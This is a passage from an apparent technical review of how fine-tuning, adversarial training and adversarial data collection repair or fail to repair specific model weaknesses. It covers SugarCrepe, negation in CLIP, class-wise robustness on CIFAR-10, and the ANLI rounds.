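In each row, the test items have the same kind of edit as the fine-tuning data, except in the last row, which uses items with an added object or attribute because SugarCrepe has no negations. For replacements and swaps, about four fifths of the gain disappeared on SugarCrepe. The control was already fairly close to human accuracy on SugarCrepe replacements, which limits how much a model could gain. That limit doesn't apply to swaps, on which people score 99.5%.

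The control, fine-tuning on ordinary captions, also accounts for much of the remaining gain. CLIP scored 63.3% on SugarCrepe swaps before any fine-tuning. Ordinary captions raised its score by 7.6 points, and false swaps added another 5.4.

SugarCrepe has a milder form of the same flaw. Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, trained a captioning model and tested it on SugarCrepe without the images. It averaged 82.4%, compared with 72.9% for CLIP. It scored about 98% or higher on items with an added object or attribute, whose false captions tend to be longer. Filtering SugarCrepe with particular models had removed the cues those models used but left others. Udandarao and colleagues recommend several true and false captions per image, and tests in which a model must match several images with several captions.

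### Newer tests of both kinds of edit

*SUGARCREPE++ Dataset* (2024) extends SugarCrepe with a second true caption in different words, and a model must score both true captions above the false one. Peleg and colleagues compared models on the two benchmarks.

| Model | SugarCrepe replacements | SugarCrepe++ replacements | SugarCrepe swaps | SugarCrepe++ swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 80.0% | 69.5% | 62.7% | 45.7% |
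| DAC-LLM | 89.4% | 53.7% | 74.6% | 32.2% |
| NegCLIP | 85.4% | 70.5% | 76.5% | 56.4% |
| CLIC | 84.8% | 76.0% | 72.6% | 61.5% |

DAC-LLM again improved on the first benchmark but scored well below CLIP on the second. NegCLIP improved on both even though it was trained only on false edits, so such training does not always cause this drop. However, NegCLIP was trained on COCO, which also supplied the images and captions for both benchmarks.

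Peleg and colleagues' CLIC method places two images side by side and gives the pair four true captions and one false one. The false caption is made by swapping a word between the two images' descriptions. One true caption repeats another with its two sentences in reverse order, so the model can't treat every reordering as false.

In *No Hard Negatives Required*, Pham, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) used no false edits. They trained SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, to match images with short phrases from their captions, such as "a red couch". On SugarCrepe++, their model scored 79.7% on replacements and 55.2% on swaps, compared with 73.5% and 49.8% for SigLIP fine-tuned on the same images and full captions. Its ImageNet accuracy was 2.4 points lower. Because its training data contained no artificial edits, it could not have learned to detect them. This is some of the best evidence that training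 can help with both replacements and swaps, though the gains are modest.

### Negation as a sign of a false caption

Work on negation has run into a similar problem. In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) gave CLIP multiple-choice questions about photographs. On one collection, CLIP answered 82% correctly when the right caption named something in the photograph, but only 3% when it named something absent from it.

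An earlier fix, ConCLIP, trained CLIP to score an image lower against a negated version of its caption. Alhamoud and colleagues found that ConCLIP gives nearly all negated captions the same vector, whatever object they mention. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues, 2026) found that ConCLIP scores negated queries below any query without a negation. ConCLIP seems to treat negation itself as the sign of a false caption, much as DAC-LLM treats edits.

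ConCLIP did slightly better than CLIP on a standard retrieval benchmark, ranking the labeled image first for 26% of negated queries, compared with 24% for CLIP. But it did worse on 900 short queries that Sammani and colleagues wrote, such as "a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier". When they had a multimodal language model check the retrieved images, ConCLIP's top image was right 30.7% of the time, compared with 44.9% for CLIP.

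A negated caption can also be true, since "no dog" correctly describes any picture without a dog. *Omni-NegCLIP* (2026) therefore trains and tests a model on negations of both present and absent objects. Alhamoud and colleagues also included true negations when they fine-tuned CLIP on tens of millions of new captions. Accuracy on their multiple-choice questions about COCO images rose from 39.2% to 54.4%, while fine-tuning on the original captions lowered it to 34.7%. Their model also improved on the short queries, scoring 53.1%. Sammani and colleagues scored slightly higher (54.3%) without fine-tuning CLIP, by shifting its internal text representations in a direction associated with negation.

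Better captions may have limited benefit while a model compares one vector for the whole image with one for the whole caption. *Know-Thy-Not* (2026) cites a theoretical argument that no model of this kind can represent both basic content and negation. In *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models*, Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2026) tested CLIP on pairs of computer-generated scenes whose captions swap the objects' properties. CLIP matched both images and both captions correctly in 1.4% of cases, compared with about 17% for random scores. Fine-tuning improved results on familiar kinds of test, but the improvement did not consistently carry over to these scenes. When Miranda and colleagues instead compared parts of each caption with parts of each image, without retraining CLIP, its score rose to 24.9%. Most of that gain came from swapped colors, where the score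 rose from 1.5% to 76.5%, while for swapped sizes it reached only 4.7%.

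## Image classifiers measured class by class

An ordinary image classifier gives each picture one label, so researchers can see which classes gain accuracy and which lose it when they train the classifier against its errors. Most of the evidence comes from adversarial training, which is similar to adversarial fine-tuning but usually replaces the main training instead of following it. At every step of adversarial training, a program generates new adversarial examples against the current model.

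### How adversarial training works

Training against an attack means solving two problems at once:

minimize over models f: the average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its label and δ is a change to its pixels. The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the δ that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the model to lower the loss on the changed images. The perturbation budget ε limits the size of δ. A common choice is 8/255, which lets each color value change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), changes the pixels in small steps. Each step moves them in the direction that raises the loss, then brings δ back within the budget if it has gone over.

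Researchers report clean accuracy, measured on unaltered images, and robust accuracy, measured on images altered by an attack. Robust accuracy depends on how well the attack searches for changes that fool the model, so a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is.

### Wide gaps on balanced data

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, compared ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs divided equally among ten classes. The table shows the two classes with the lowest error rates and the two with the highest after ordinary training.

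| Class | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, ordinary training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 98.2% | 93.9% | 0% | 65.7% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 0% | 59.2% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 0% | 33.6% |
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 0% | 17.3% |
| All ten classes | about 93% | 84.5% | 0% | 43.6% |

Adversarial training made all four classes more robust, so the average isn't hiding a complete failure. But 43.6% is a poor guide to how the model treats cats, which it still gets wrong about five times in six under attack. Training against the attack also cost cats 23.5 points of clean accuracy and cars only 4.3. (The paper gives slightly different clean figures for cats in different places, between 65.2 and 67.2%.)

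Equal robust accuracy before training means little, since the attack succeeded on every image. Clean accuracy is a fairer comparison, and its gap between cars and cats grew from 9.5 to 28.7 points. But the error rate roughly tripled for both classes (3.1 times for cats, 3.4 times for cars), so these figures alone would also fit a general loss of accuracy that multiplies every class's errors by a similar amount. Xu and colleagues raise this possibility, and it is one reason they turned to a formal model.

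Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, found the same pattern with other classifiers. In their tests of a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, accuracy on the worst class was about 9 points below average after ordinary training and about 30 points below after adversarial training. Cats were usually the worst class.

They also checked whether different models are weak on the same classes. For each model, they listed how far each class lay above or below the model's average, then compared the lists by cosine similarity, where 1 means identical patterns. Every pair of architectures scored above 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and above 0.88 on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Changing the optimizer or the learning-rate schedule made almost no difference. The pattern was weaker on handwritten digits, where one pair of architectures scored only 0.64. Weak classes still seem far more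 predictable than the word-overlap failures, which varied widely between copies of BERT, and the cause probably lies mostly in the images.

### Why the harder class loses

Xu and colleagues explain the gap with two classes of points that each follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution). The classes are equally common, and one is more spread out than the other:

- class +1: x ~ N(θ, K²σ²I)
- class −1: x ~ N(−θ, σ²I)

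Each of the d coordinates of θ equals η, and K is greater than 1, so class +1 is the harder one. The best linear classifier adds up the coordinates and compares the total with a threshold. The argument then runs as follows:

1. With the centers far apart, ordinary training places the boundary nearer the compact class, because the spread-out class needs more room.
2. An attacker with budget ε can move every coordinate by ε towards the other class. Training against this attack is therefore the same as ordinary training on two classes whose centers are closer together, at η − ε and −(η − ε) on each coordinate.
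3. When the centers are closer, more of the disputed ground lies where the compact class is densest. Giving that ground to the compact class saves more errors than it causes.
4. The boundary therefore moves towards the spread-out class. On clean images, errors rise for that class and fall for the other.

A made-up example with a single coordinate shows how large the effect can be. The harder class is centered at 2 with a standard deviation of 2, the easier class is centered at −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the attack budget is 1. Ordinary training puts the boundary at −0.34, and adversarial training puts it at 0.24.

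| Accuracy | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Harder class, clean | 87.9% | 81.1% |
| Easier class, clean | 95.2% | 98.7% |
| Harder class, under attack | 74.9% | 64.8% |
| Easier class, under attack | 74.5% | 89.2% |
| Average, under attack | 74.7% | 77.0% |

Average robust accuracy rises by 2.3 points, but the harder class loses 10 points against the attack the training was meant to resist. Average clean accuracy falls by less than two points, so a general loss of accuracy does not fully explain the wider gap.

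The model captures only how the boundary moves. Real networks start with robust accuracy near zero and learn new features during adversarial training, which is presumably why cats improved somewhat on CIFAR-10 while the harder class in the model does not improve.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) argue in *DAFA* that a class is hard mainly because it resembles other classes. They trained a robust classifier on cats and four other animals, and cats had the lowest robust accuracy of the five. When they trained one on the same cat images and four classes of non-animals, cats had the highest. A property of the cat images alone, such as their variety, can't explain that reversal.

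Across the ten classes, robust accuracy was also higher for classes that were farther, on average, from the others, and it showed no apparent relation to a class's variance. This evidence is weaker than the cat experiment because the distances came from the trained model's own representation, and a model that confuses two classes tends to place them close together.

The two explanations are compatible. In the two-class version that Lee and colleagues analyze, the harder class still has the larger variance, and moving the classes apart shrinks the difference in their accuracy. If the variances were equal, the best boundary would lie halfway between the centers, and the classes would be equally hard. But with three classes in a row, the middle one is hardest even if all have the same variance, because it has a neighbor on each side.

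### What gains for the worst class cost

An obvious remedy for classes that adversarial training neglects is to give them more weight. After every pass through the data, Benz and colleagues raised the weight of each class below the average and lowered the weight of each class above it. Robust accuracy on cats rose by about 7 points, but the average across all classes fell from 48.8% to 40.2%. Since the ten classes are equal in size, the other nine must have lost about 10 points each on average.

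Other methods lower average accuracy much less. Xu and colleagues gave weak classes more weight and a larger perturbation budget. This raised robust accuracy from 17.3 to 30.5% in the worst class and from 43.6 to 47.3% on average, while average clean accuracy fell from 84.5 to 83.0%. Part of the average gain probably came from the larger budgets, which make the attacks used in training stronger. In the same tests, TRADES, a standard method that separately penalizes any change of answer under attack, reached an average robust accuracy of 50.7% with a strong penalty, 3.4 points higher than the fairer method.

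Lee and colleagues designed DAFA to take weight mainly from a weak class's close neighbors. For each pair of classes, it moves weight from the easier class to the harder one. The amount depends on how much probability the model gives the easier class on images of the harder one, so DAFA moves a lot of weight to cats from dogs and little from trucks. The weights scale both the loss and the perturbation budget. The table compares DAFA with TRADES and four earlier methods for protecting weak classes on CIFAR-10. FRL is the method of Xu and colleagues.

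| Method | Average clean accuracy | Worst-class clean accuracy | Average robust accuracy | Worst-class robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 82.0% | 65.7% | 49.8% | 21.3% |
| FRL | 83.0% | 71.9% | 44.7% | 25.8% |
| CFA | 79.8% | 65.2% | 50.8% | 27.6% |
| BAT | 87.2% | 74.0% | 45.9% | 17.8% |
| WAT | 81.0% | 70.6% | 46.3% | 28.6% |
| DAFA | 81.6% | 67.9% | 49.1% | 30.5% |

DAFA raised robust accuracy in the worst class by 9.2 points and lowered average robust accuracy by less than one point. If cats were the worst class both times, the other nine classes lost a little under two points on average. CFA raised both robust scores but lowered clean accuracy. A developer who checked only clean images would have chosen BAT, which had the best clean scores in the table but the lowest robust accuracy in the worst class.

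DAFA's benefits were smaller on harder data. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it raised robust accuracy in the worst class only from 1.3% to 2.3%. On STL-10, another ten-class dataset, it raised worst-class robust accuracy from 7.7% to 10.7% but lowered the average by 1.4 points.

In *TRIX*, Medi, Jung and Keuper (2025) vary the kind of attack as well as its strength. They use attacks that push towards any wrong answer for weak classes, and milder attacks that push towards a randomly chosen wrong class for strong ones. On the same three datasets, they report higher worst-class accuracy on both clean and attacked images, with overall accuracy preserved. So improving the worst class often lowers average accuracy, but the drop varies widely between methods and can be close to zero.

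Conversely, average accuracy can rise a lot while the gaps between classes barely narrow. In *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, Amerehi and Healy (2025) fine-tuned an already trained ResNet-50 on attacked ImageNet pictures, so this is adversarial fine-tuning in the strict sense. In one version, they extended each label to mark the image as altered, so the model had to recognize the alteration as well as the object. The table gives average accuracy and, in brackets, its standard deviation between classes in percentage points.

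| Model | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 79.1% (15.7) | 5.9% (4.7) |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 67.8% (17.8) | 29.7% (15.8) |
| Adversarial fine-tuning with extra labels | 73.3% (16.8) | 67.3% (15.3) |

The extra labels raised average robust accuracy by almost 38 points, but the spread in robust accuracy between classes fell by less than half a point. On clean images, adversarial fine-tuning had widened the spread, and the extra labels reversed about half of that increase.

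Amerehi and Healy measured robust accuracy only with PGD, which follows the slope of the model's loss. PGD can fail when that slope is misleading, even though harmful changes still exist within the budget. A gain this large from a change of labels should also be tested with an attack that does not rely on the slope, which would help rule out this failure.

Wrong labels account for some of the differences between classes. When Amerehi and Healy rescored the clean images with corrected labels that allow several right answers, the spread for the standard model fell from 15.7 to 12.8 points. With the corrected labels, adversarial fine-tuning still widened the spread from 12.8 to 15.2 points.

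### Training that backfires against its own attack

In all these experiments, adversarial training raised average robust accuracy above that of ordinary training. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2023) show in *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy* that it can also lower robust accuracy, even when training and testing use the same attack. Their result requires few training examples and an attack that removes information about the class, for example by covering or darkening part of the object.

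They prove it for a simple linear case. Only the first of d coordinates carries information, and it equals r/2 for one class and −r/2 for the other. The rest are random noise. The attacker can move the first coordinate by up to ε, which is less than r/2, so the correct answer never changes. With fewer than d − 1 training examples, the noise coordinates alone can separate the classes in the training data by coincidence. Training gives the classifier weights in the ratio

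weight on the informative coordinate : weight on the noise = (r − 2ε) : 2γ

where γ measures how well the noise happens to separate the training examples. A larger budget in training makes the informative coordinate look less useful, so the classifier leans more on noise that won't help with new examples.

In one of their simulated settings, r is 12, ε is 4, and there are 50 examples with 1,000 coordinates, which makes γ about 4.4. Adversarial training cuts the weight on the informative coordinate from 12 to 4, compared with about 9 for the noise. By their formula, the error rate under attack rises from under 1% to about 18%.

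The same thing happened with real images. An earlier version of the paper (2022) gives results for four networks trained on 500 CIFAR-10 images, where the attack blacks out a two-by-two-pixel square. Each cell shows the result for ordinary training first and adversarial training second.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Images on which the attack changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
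| ResNet-34 | 56% → 48% | 36% → 34% | 50% → 40% |
| ResNet-50 | 55% → 47% | 38% → 32% | 47% → 45% |
| VGG-11 | 60% → 52% | 45% → 37% | 43% → 34% |
| VGG-16 | 59% → 50% | 40% → 35% | 48% → 42% |

All four networks misclassified so many more images before any attack that their accuracy under attack fell as well. A developer could miss this harm because, as the last column shows, the networks also became less likely to change their answer under attack, which looks like progress. Searching harder for the most damaging square during training made the result worse.

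Clarysse and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, to tell water birds from land birds, which is closer to how developers fine-tune. With 20 training images and each method stopped at its best point, accuracy under an attack that brightened or darkened the bird was 66.5% after adversarial training and 70.9% after ordinary training. Adversarial training helped against this attack with a few hundred images, and against motion blur with 50.

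The harm did not appear with the usual small changes spread over all pixels, even with few images. The risk is therefore specific, but it matters to developers who have collected only a few dozen examples of an object half hidden or badly lit.

### New images for a diagnosed weakness

Some of the better evidence for targeted repair in image classifiers comes from adding realistic pictures of a group that the model handles badly. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeFix*, look for groups that are both rare and difficult, such as people with a certain hair color in a test of whether a person is wearing lipstick. Their method has four steps:

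1. A vision-language model suggests attributes, such as hair color or emotion, and another model records their values for every image. A value counts as a weakness if it occurs in fewer than 5% of the validation images and accuracy on those images is at least one point below average.
2. An image generator edits existing training pictures to have that value. It follows the outlines of the original, and the label stays the same.
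3. A vision-language model checks each new picture and discards those that lack the intended value or no longer match their label.
4. The researchers add the remaining pictures to the training data and retrain the classifier.

Yellow and red hair were both rare in the lipstick data, but only yellow hair was a weakness for CLIP. Adding pictures of people with yellow hair raised accuracy on that group by 5.14 points. When Xu, Zhang and colleagues added pictures of people with red hair for comparison, accuracy on the red-haired group fell by 0.81 points. Adding pictures of a rare group did not always help that group, so diagnosing the model's weaknesses first seems to matter.

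The number of added pictures doesn't explain the gains either. Adding 1,000 generated pictures that targeted no weakness barely changed CLIP's overall accuracy, from 89.85% to 89.86%. Adding 1,000 of the edited and checked pictures, which targeted yellow hair, brown skin and sad expressions together, raised it to 90.72%. The generator also made the two sets differently, so the comparison is not quite a matched control.

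The comparison between hair colors may overstate the method's benefit, though. Xu, Zhang and colleagues used the same validation images to find the weak groups and to measure the improvement. They picked yellow hair partly because it scored low on those images, so some of its gain could be regression to the mean. They did not pick red hair for a low score, so it had no such advantage. A more direct control would compare the yellow-haired group's accuracy after the two kinds of addition, using images that were not used to find the weak groups.

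In a second test, on ten kinds of household object, Xu, Zhang and colleagues targeted pink objects and fabric textures with 100 new pictures. Accuracy on pink objects rose from 69.90 to 74.76%, which fits five more correct answers among 103 images. Accuracy on fabric textures rose from 65.85 to 75.61%, which fits four more among 41 images, or at most 12 among 123. Overall accuracy rose from 71.81 to 74.08%, or 59 more correct answers on 2,600 images. Both groups were small, and although they improved by more than the average, at least 42 of the 59 additional correct answers must have come from images in neither group.

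Choosing a fix by overall accuracy would also have been a mistake in the lipstick test. Of the ResNets trained with 10,000 added pictures, the one given only sad expressions had the highest overall accuracy, 91.76%, compared with 91.71% for the one whose added pictures combined red hair, brown skin and sad expressions. But the first model still scored below average on sad faces, and it had seven weaknesses by the researchers' definition, compared with four for the second model and ten for the original.

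### Failures that cut across classes

Class-level results can show whether a higher average comes only from a shift towards one label. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised robust accuracy in all four classes in the table, so the gain was not only such a shift. Benz and colleagues probably did cause one when they trained an ordinary classifier with errors on cats weighted 100 times as heavily as other errors. Accuracy on cats rose from 83.7 to 97.0%, but overall accuracy fell from 92.9 to 60.9%, so average accuracy on the other nine classes must have dropped from about 94 to 57%.

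A classifier that confuses cats with dogs makes errors in two cells of the confusion matrix, cats labeled as dogs and dogs labeled as cats. Benz and colleagues found that such mistakes tend to be about equally common in both directions. Moving the decision boundary improves one class by making the other worse, while learning to tell the animals apart would reduce the errors in both cells. A developer can tell which happened by checking the two cells together.

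Other failures don't fit naturally into the matrix. In the same study, random noise cut a classifier's average accuracy from 93.7% to 41.6%, yet accuracy on frogs was strikingly high because the model labelled many noisy pictures of other things as frogs. The model may only be reacting to the noise, even though its per-class accuracy suggests that it recognizes noisy frogs. The class with the lowest accuracy also depends on the kind of damage. It was cats under an adversarial attack and dogs under most natural corruptions, such as frost.

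To study failures of this kind, Amerehi and Healy used ImageNet pictures that people had annotated with 16 factors, including pose, size and color. They divided the error rate on pictures with each factor by the model's overall error rate. By this measure, the adversarially trained models improved on unusual styles and textures. But the ratio has the same weakness as the drops in performance that *Seirênes* reports. For the model without extra labels, the overall error rate on clean images rose from 20.9% to 32.2%, so its ratio for unusual textures could fall even if it made more errors on them.

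Class-level accuracy, like an overall average, can hide the repair of a small slice. In the household-object test, if the five pink objects the model newly got right were spread evenly over the ten classes, they would add only about 0.2 points to each class's accuracy.

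## Adversarial data collected from people over several rounds

Most of the fixes so far began with a failure researchers had already named. Developers can instead pay people to fool the model in any way they can, retrain it on what those people find, and ask them to fool the new version. Developers hope each round will remove more weaknesses, but progress is hard to measure because each new test set consists of whatever the latest model got wrong.

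### Three rounds of Adversarial NLI

Nie and colleagues built Adversarial NLI (ANLI) this way in three rounds. Writers saw the probability the model gave each label and could try again if the model answered correctly, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. The test sets contain only examples that the model got wrong and whose labels other people confirmed, but the training data also includes hypotheses that did not fool the model.

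| Round | Model to fool | Its training data | Source of passages | Hypotheses that were confirmed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | SNLI and MultiNLI | Wikipedia | 18.3% |
| 2 | RoBERTa | The same, plus FEVER (a fact-checking dataset) and round 1 | Wikipedia | 8.1% |
| 3 | RoBERTa | The same, plus round 2 | Wikipedia, news, fiction, how-to guides and others | 8.6% (6.9% for Wikipedia) |

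The drop after round 1 can't be attributed to the adversarial data alone, because the researchers also switched to a stronger kind of model. The next table shows how the test accuracy of one model, RoBERTa, changed as they added training data. Random guessing would give 33.3% in every column.

| Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MultiNLI | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% | 92.6% | 90.8% |
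| Plus FEVER | 54.0% | 24.2% | 22.4% | 92.7% | 90.6% |
| Plus round 1 | 68.7% | 19.3% | 22.0% | 92.8% | 90.9% |
| Plus round 2 | 71.2% | 44.3% | 20.4% | 92.9% | 91.0% |
| Plus round 3 | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% | 92.6% | 91.0% |

Each round's data raised accuracy on that round's test by 15 to 25 points. It did not raise accuracy on the next round, but the writers had chosen those items to fool RoBERTa. BERT is a fairer test because nobody was trying to fool it after round 1. Training BERT on round 1 raised its accuracy from 28.9 to 32.6% on round 2 and from 28.8 to 29.3% on round 3. Adding round 2 brought its round 3 accuracy to 33.4%, the level of guessing, while training on round 3 itself brought it to 46.1%. So most of what BERT learned from the earlier rounds did not help with later failures.

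Nie and colleagues report the best scores to date on SNLI and MultiNLI, but most of that lead did not come from their adversarial data, ANLI. The previous best on SNLI was 91.6%, and their RoBERTa scored 92.6% without training on ANLI. Adding ANLI raised accuracy by at most 0.3 points on SNLI and 0.2 on MultiNLI.

The researchers also replaced part of the SNLI and MultiNLI training data with an equal number of ANLI examples, to check whether ANLI helped merely by adding more data. Development accuracy rose from 45.1 to 72.6% on ANLI's round 1, from 26.1 to 42.9% on round 2 and from 27.1 to 42.0% on round 3. On SNLI it fell from 92.5 to 92.3%, and on MultiNLI's two development sets it went from 89.8 to 90.3% and from 89.7 to 89.6%. The researchers conclude that adversarial data is more efficient, even for the ordinary benchmarks. That is clearly right for ANLI's own tests, but the half-point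 gain on MultiNLI is no more than the normal variation between training runs. ANLI's passages are also much longer than SNLI's, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writers trying to fool a model. A closer control would use hypotheses written about the same passages without that aim.

### Gains on some failure types and not others

Nie and colleagues also ran RoBERTa on a set of automatically built stress tests, with and without ANLI in its training data.

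| Stress test | Without ANLI | With ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical reasoning | 62.1% | 80.6% |
| Antonyms | 81.6% | 85.9% |
| Length mismatch | 88.0% | 88.4% |
| Negation | 61.9% | 62.2% |
| Spelling errors | 86.2% | 86.3% |
| Word overlap | 67.9% | 67.4% |

The average over the six tests rose from 74.6% to 78.5%, and numerical reasoning accounted for four fifths of the rise. The paper lists negation and word overlap among the tests for which ANLI seems particularly useful, but RoBERTa's scores on both barely changed.

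The numerical gain is large and comes from a source quite unlike ANLI, so it is decent evidence of transfer. But it doesn't show that RoBERTa learned arithmetic, because Liu and colleagues scored 82% on a stress test of this kind with three rules that ignore the numbers.

### What the writers exploited

Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, tagged all 3,200 development items by hand to find out which kinds of reasoning had fooled the models. One expert spent several hundred hours applying 40 tags, grouped under a few broad types. The expert applied a tag only if that kind of reasoning helped to decide the label, and an item could have several tags. For example, one passage describes a 2004 remake of a 1978 film with the same title, and the hypothesis, written in 2019, is that the film is both 41 and 15 years old. The expert tagged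 this item as numerical, as needing outside facts and as wordplay. A second expert tagged 200 items and agreed with the first on 92% of decisions about the broad types.

The share of items that needed numerical reasoning fell from 40.8% in round 1 to 38.5% in round 2 and 20.3% in round 3. Over the same rounds, the share of the "basic" type, which includes negation, comparisons and word meaning, grew from 31.4% to 50.2%. One might infer that training on the early rounds had largely fixed the models' trouble with numbers.

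The probability each model assigned to the correct label seems to support this. In the table, the "round 2 model" is the one writers tried to fool in round 2, after it had trained on round 1.

| Type of reasoning | Round 1 items, round 1 model | Round 1 items, round 2 model | Round 2 items, round 2 model | Round 2 items, round 3 model | Round 3 items, round 3 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
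| Basic | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Reference (such as pronouns and names) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Tricky (such as wordplay and implied meaning) | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Outside facts and plausibility | 0.12 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

After each round of training, the probabilities rose for every type, and they fell again when the next round began. Both changes are partly due to selection and regression to the mean, since each round's items are all errors made by the model used to collect them. The first rise also includes the effect of switching from BERT to RoBERTa. Numerical items gained the most in the second rise (0.31, against 0.21 to 0.28 for the other types), which might reflect some extra learning about numbers. But on round 3 items, the model did at least as badly on numbers as on any other type.

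The falling share of numerical items is very weak evidence about the models, because the passages changed. Wikipedia articles often open with dates and ages, and round 3 added sources that contain fewer of them. Williams and colleagues found numerical reasoning in 39.7% of the Wikipedia items but only 17.2% of those from news, 10.5% from how-to guides and 3.5% from fiction. They warn that the source of the text probably has a large effect on their results. It can account for the whole drop. The Wikipedia figure, combined with the shares for rounds 1 and 2, implies that about 40% of the Wikipedia items in round 3 were numerical, almost the same as in round 1.

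The numerical share of errors could stay stable even if the models improved, because it measures numerical errors only relative to other errors. If the development items are typical of all the confirmed errors, the models made about 7.5 numerical errors per 100 hypotheses about Wikipedia passages in round 1, 3.1 in round 2 and 2.8 in round 3. Most of that decline coincided with the switch to RoBERTa. The writers may also have tried fewer numerical hypotheses once they saw that these fooled the models less often.

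Another experiment shows how much the mix of errors depends on the model people are trying to fool. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) had people write questions about passages to fool BiDAF, BERT or RoBERTa, all trained only on SQuAD. In samples of 100 questions, 11% of those written against BiDAF required a comparison, against 1% for BERT and 3% for RoBERTa. If these had been three successive rounds, adversarial training would have seemed to fix the models' failure on comparisons, even though none of them had trained on adversarial questions.

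### Retraining the same model on the same data

Bartolo and colleagues also measured how much of an apparent repair comes from retraining alone. They kept only questions that the model in use had answered wrongly, so it scored 0% on them by construction. They trained ten new copies of each model on the same SQuAD data, changing only the random seed. The table gives the share of answers that exactly matched the writer's, on 1,000 held-out questions written against each model. The last column gives this share after they added 10,000 other questions written against the same model to the training data.

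| Model | Original copy | New copies, same data | New copies, adversarial questions added |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 0% | 11.6% | 14.4% |
| BERT | 0% | 18.9% (24.4% in another set of runs) | 43.7% |
| RoBERTa | 0% | 16.1% | 34.7% |

Retraining on the old data produced four fifths of the apparent improvement for BiDAF and nearly half for RoBERTa. These shares directly measure regression to the mean, and are similar to those implied by the earlier experiments on other tasks.

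BERT and RoBERTa still gained at least about 19 points over this baseline, with no loss on SQuAD. A comparison with equal amounts of data also favored adversarial training. RoBERTa scored 41.0 F1 on new questions written to fool it after training on 10,000 questions of that kind, but only 22.1 after training on 10,000 ordinary questions about the same passages. So these models learned something general about hard questions from the adversarial ones. People matched the writer's answer on 58.7% of the RoBERTa questions, so the models still had plenty of room to improve.

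### A randomized study and a longer one

Two larger studies tested whether adversarial writing produces better training data than ordinary writing, and they reached different conclusions.

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, randomly assigned 741 paid writers to three groups. One group tried to fool the model BERT, one tried to fool the model ELECTRA, and one wrote questions with no model present. All three groups saw the same Wikipedia passages and received the same base pay, with a bonus for fooling the model. The researchers then built training sets with the same number of questions about each passage. One set contained only questions that had fooled BERT, another contained a random sample of the questions written to fool it, and a third contained questions written with no model present.

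The next table gives RoBERTa's exact-match scores after training on these sets, alone or with 23,100 existing questions. The first column averages the three tests built by Bartolo and colleagues. DROP is a dataset with many questions involving comparisons and arithmetic, and its question writers also had to fool a model. The last column averages 11 other question-answering datasets.

| Training questions | Adversarial tests | DROP | 11 other datasets |
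|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.3% | 24.4% | 45.7% |
| Adversarial, random selection | 33.5% | 38.1% | 43.0% |
| Adversarial, only those that fooled BERT | 32.8% | 34.1% | 38.3% |
| Existing questions only | 26.7% | 37.2% | 47.4% |
| Existing and ordinary | 28.7% | 40.2% | 48.4% |
| Existing and adversarial, random selection | 37.0% | 46.5% | 47.1% |
| Existing and adversarial, only those that fooled BERT | 36.9% | 43.3% | 42.1% |

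Kaushik and colleagues found that training on adversarial questions improved results on adversarial tests but mostly worsened them elsewhere. With BERT, training on ordinary questions gave significantly better results than training on adversarial ones on nine of the 12 outside datasets. They conclude that adversarial data offers no clear benefit for general robustness.

Their results for DROP are more encouraging for targeted repair. Adding a random selection of adversarial questions to the existing ones raised the DROP score by 9.3 points, compared with 3.0 for the same number of ordinary questions, and barely lowered scores on the other 11 datasets. The adversarial writers in the BERT group asked more numerical questions than the ordinary writers (18 in a sample of 100, against 7), perhaps because they noticed that BERT was weak on such questions.

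Fine-tuning on only the questions that had fooled BERT was worse than using a random selection, and it lowered the average on the 11 other datasets by more than five points. One reason may be that these questions were less varied. Of 1,130 held-out questions, 148 began with "when" in the ordinary set, 103 in the random adversarial set and only 50 among those that had fooled BERT. Wrong labels may also have contributed, since they are more common among questions a model appears to get wrong, and Kaushik and colleagues had other people check only about a fifth of the questions.

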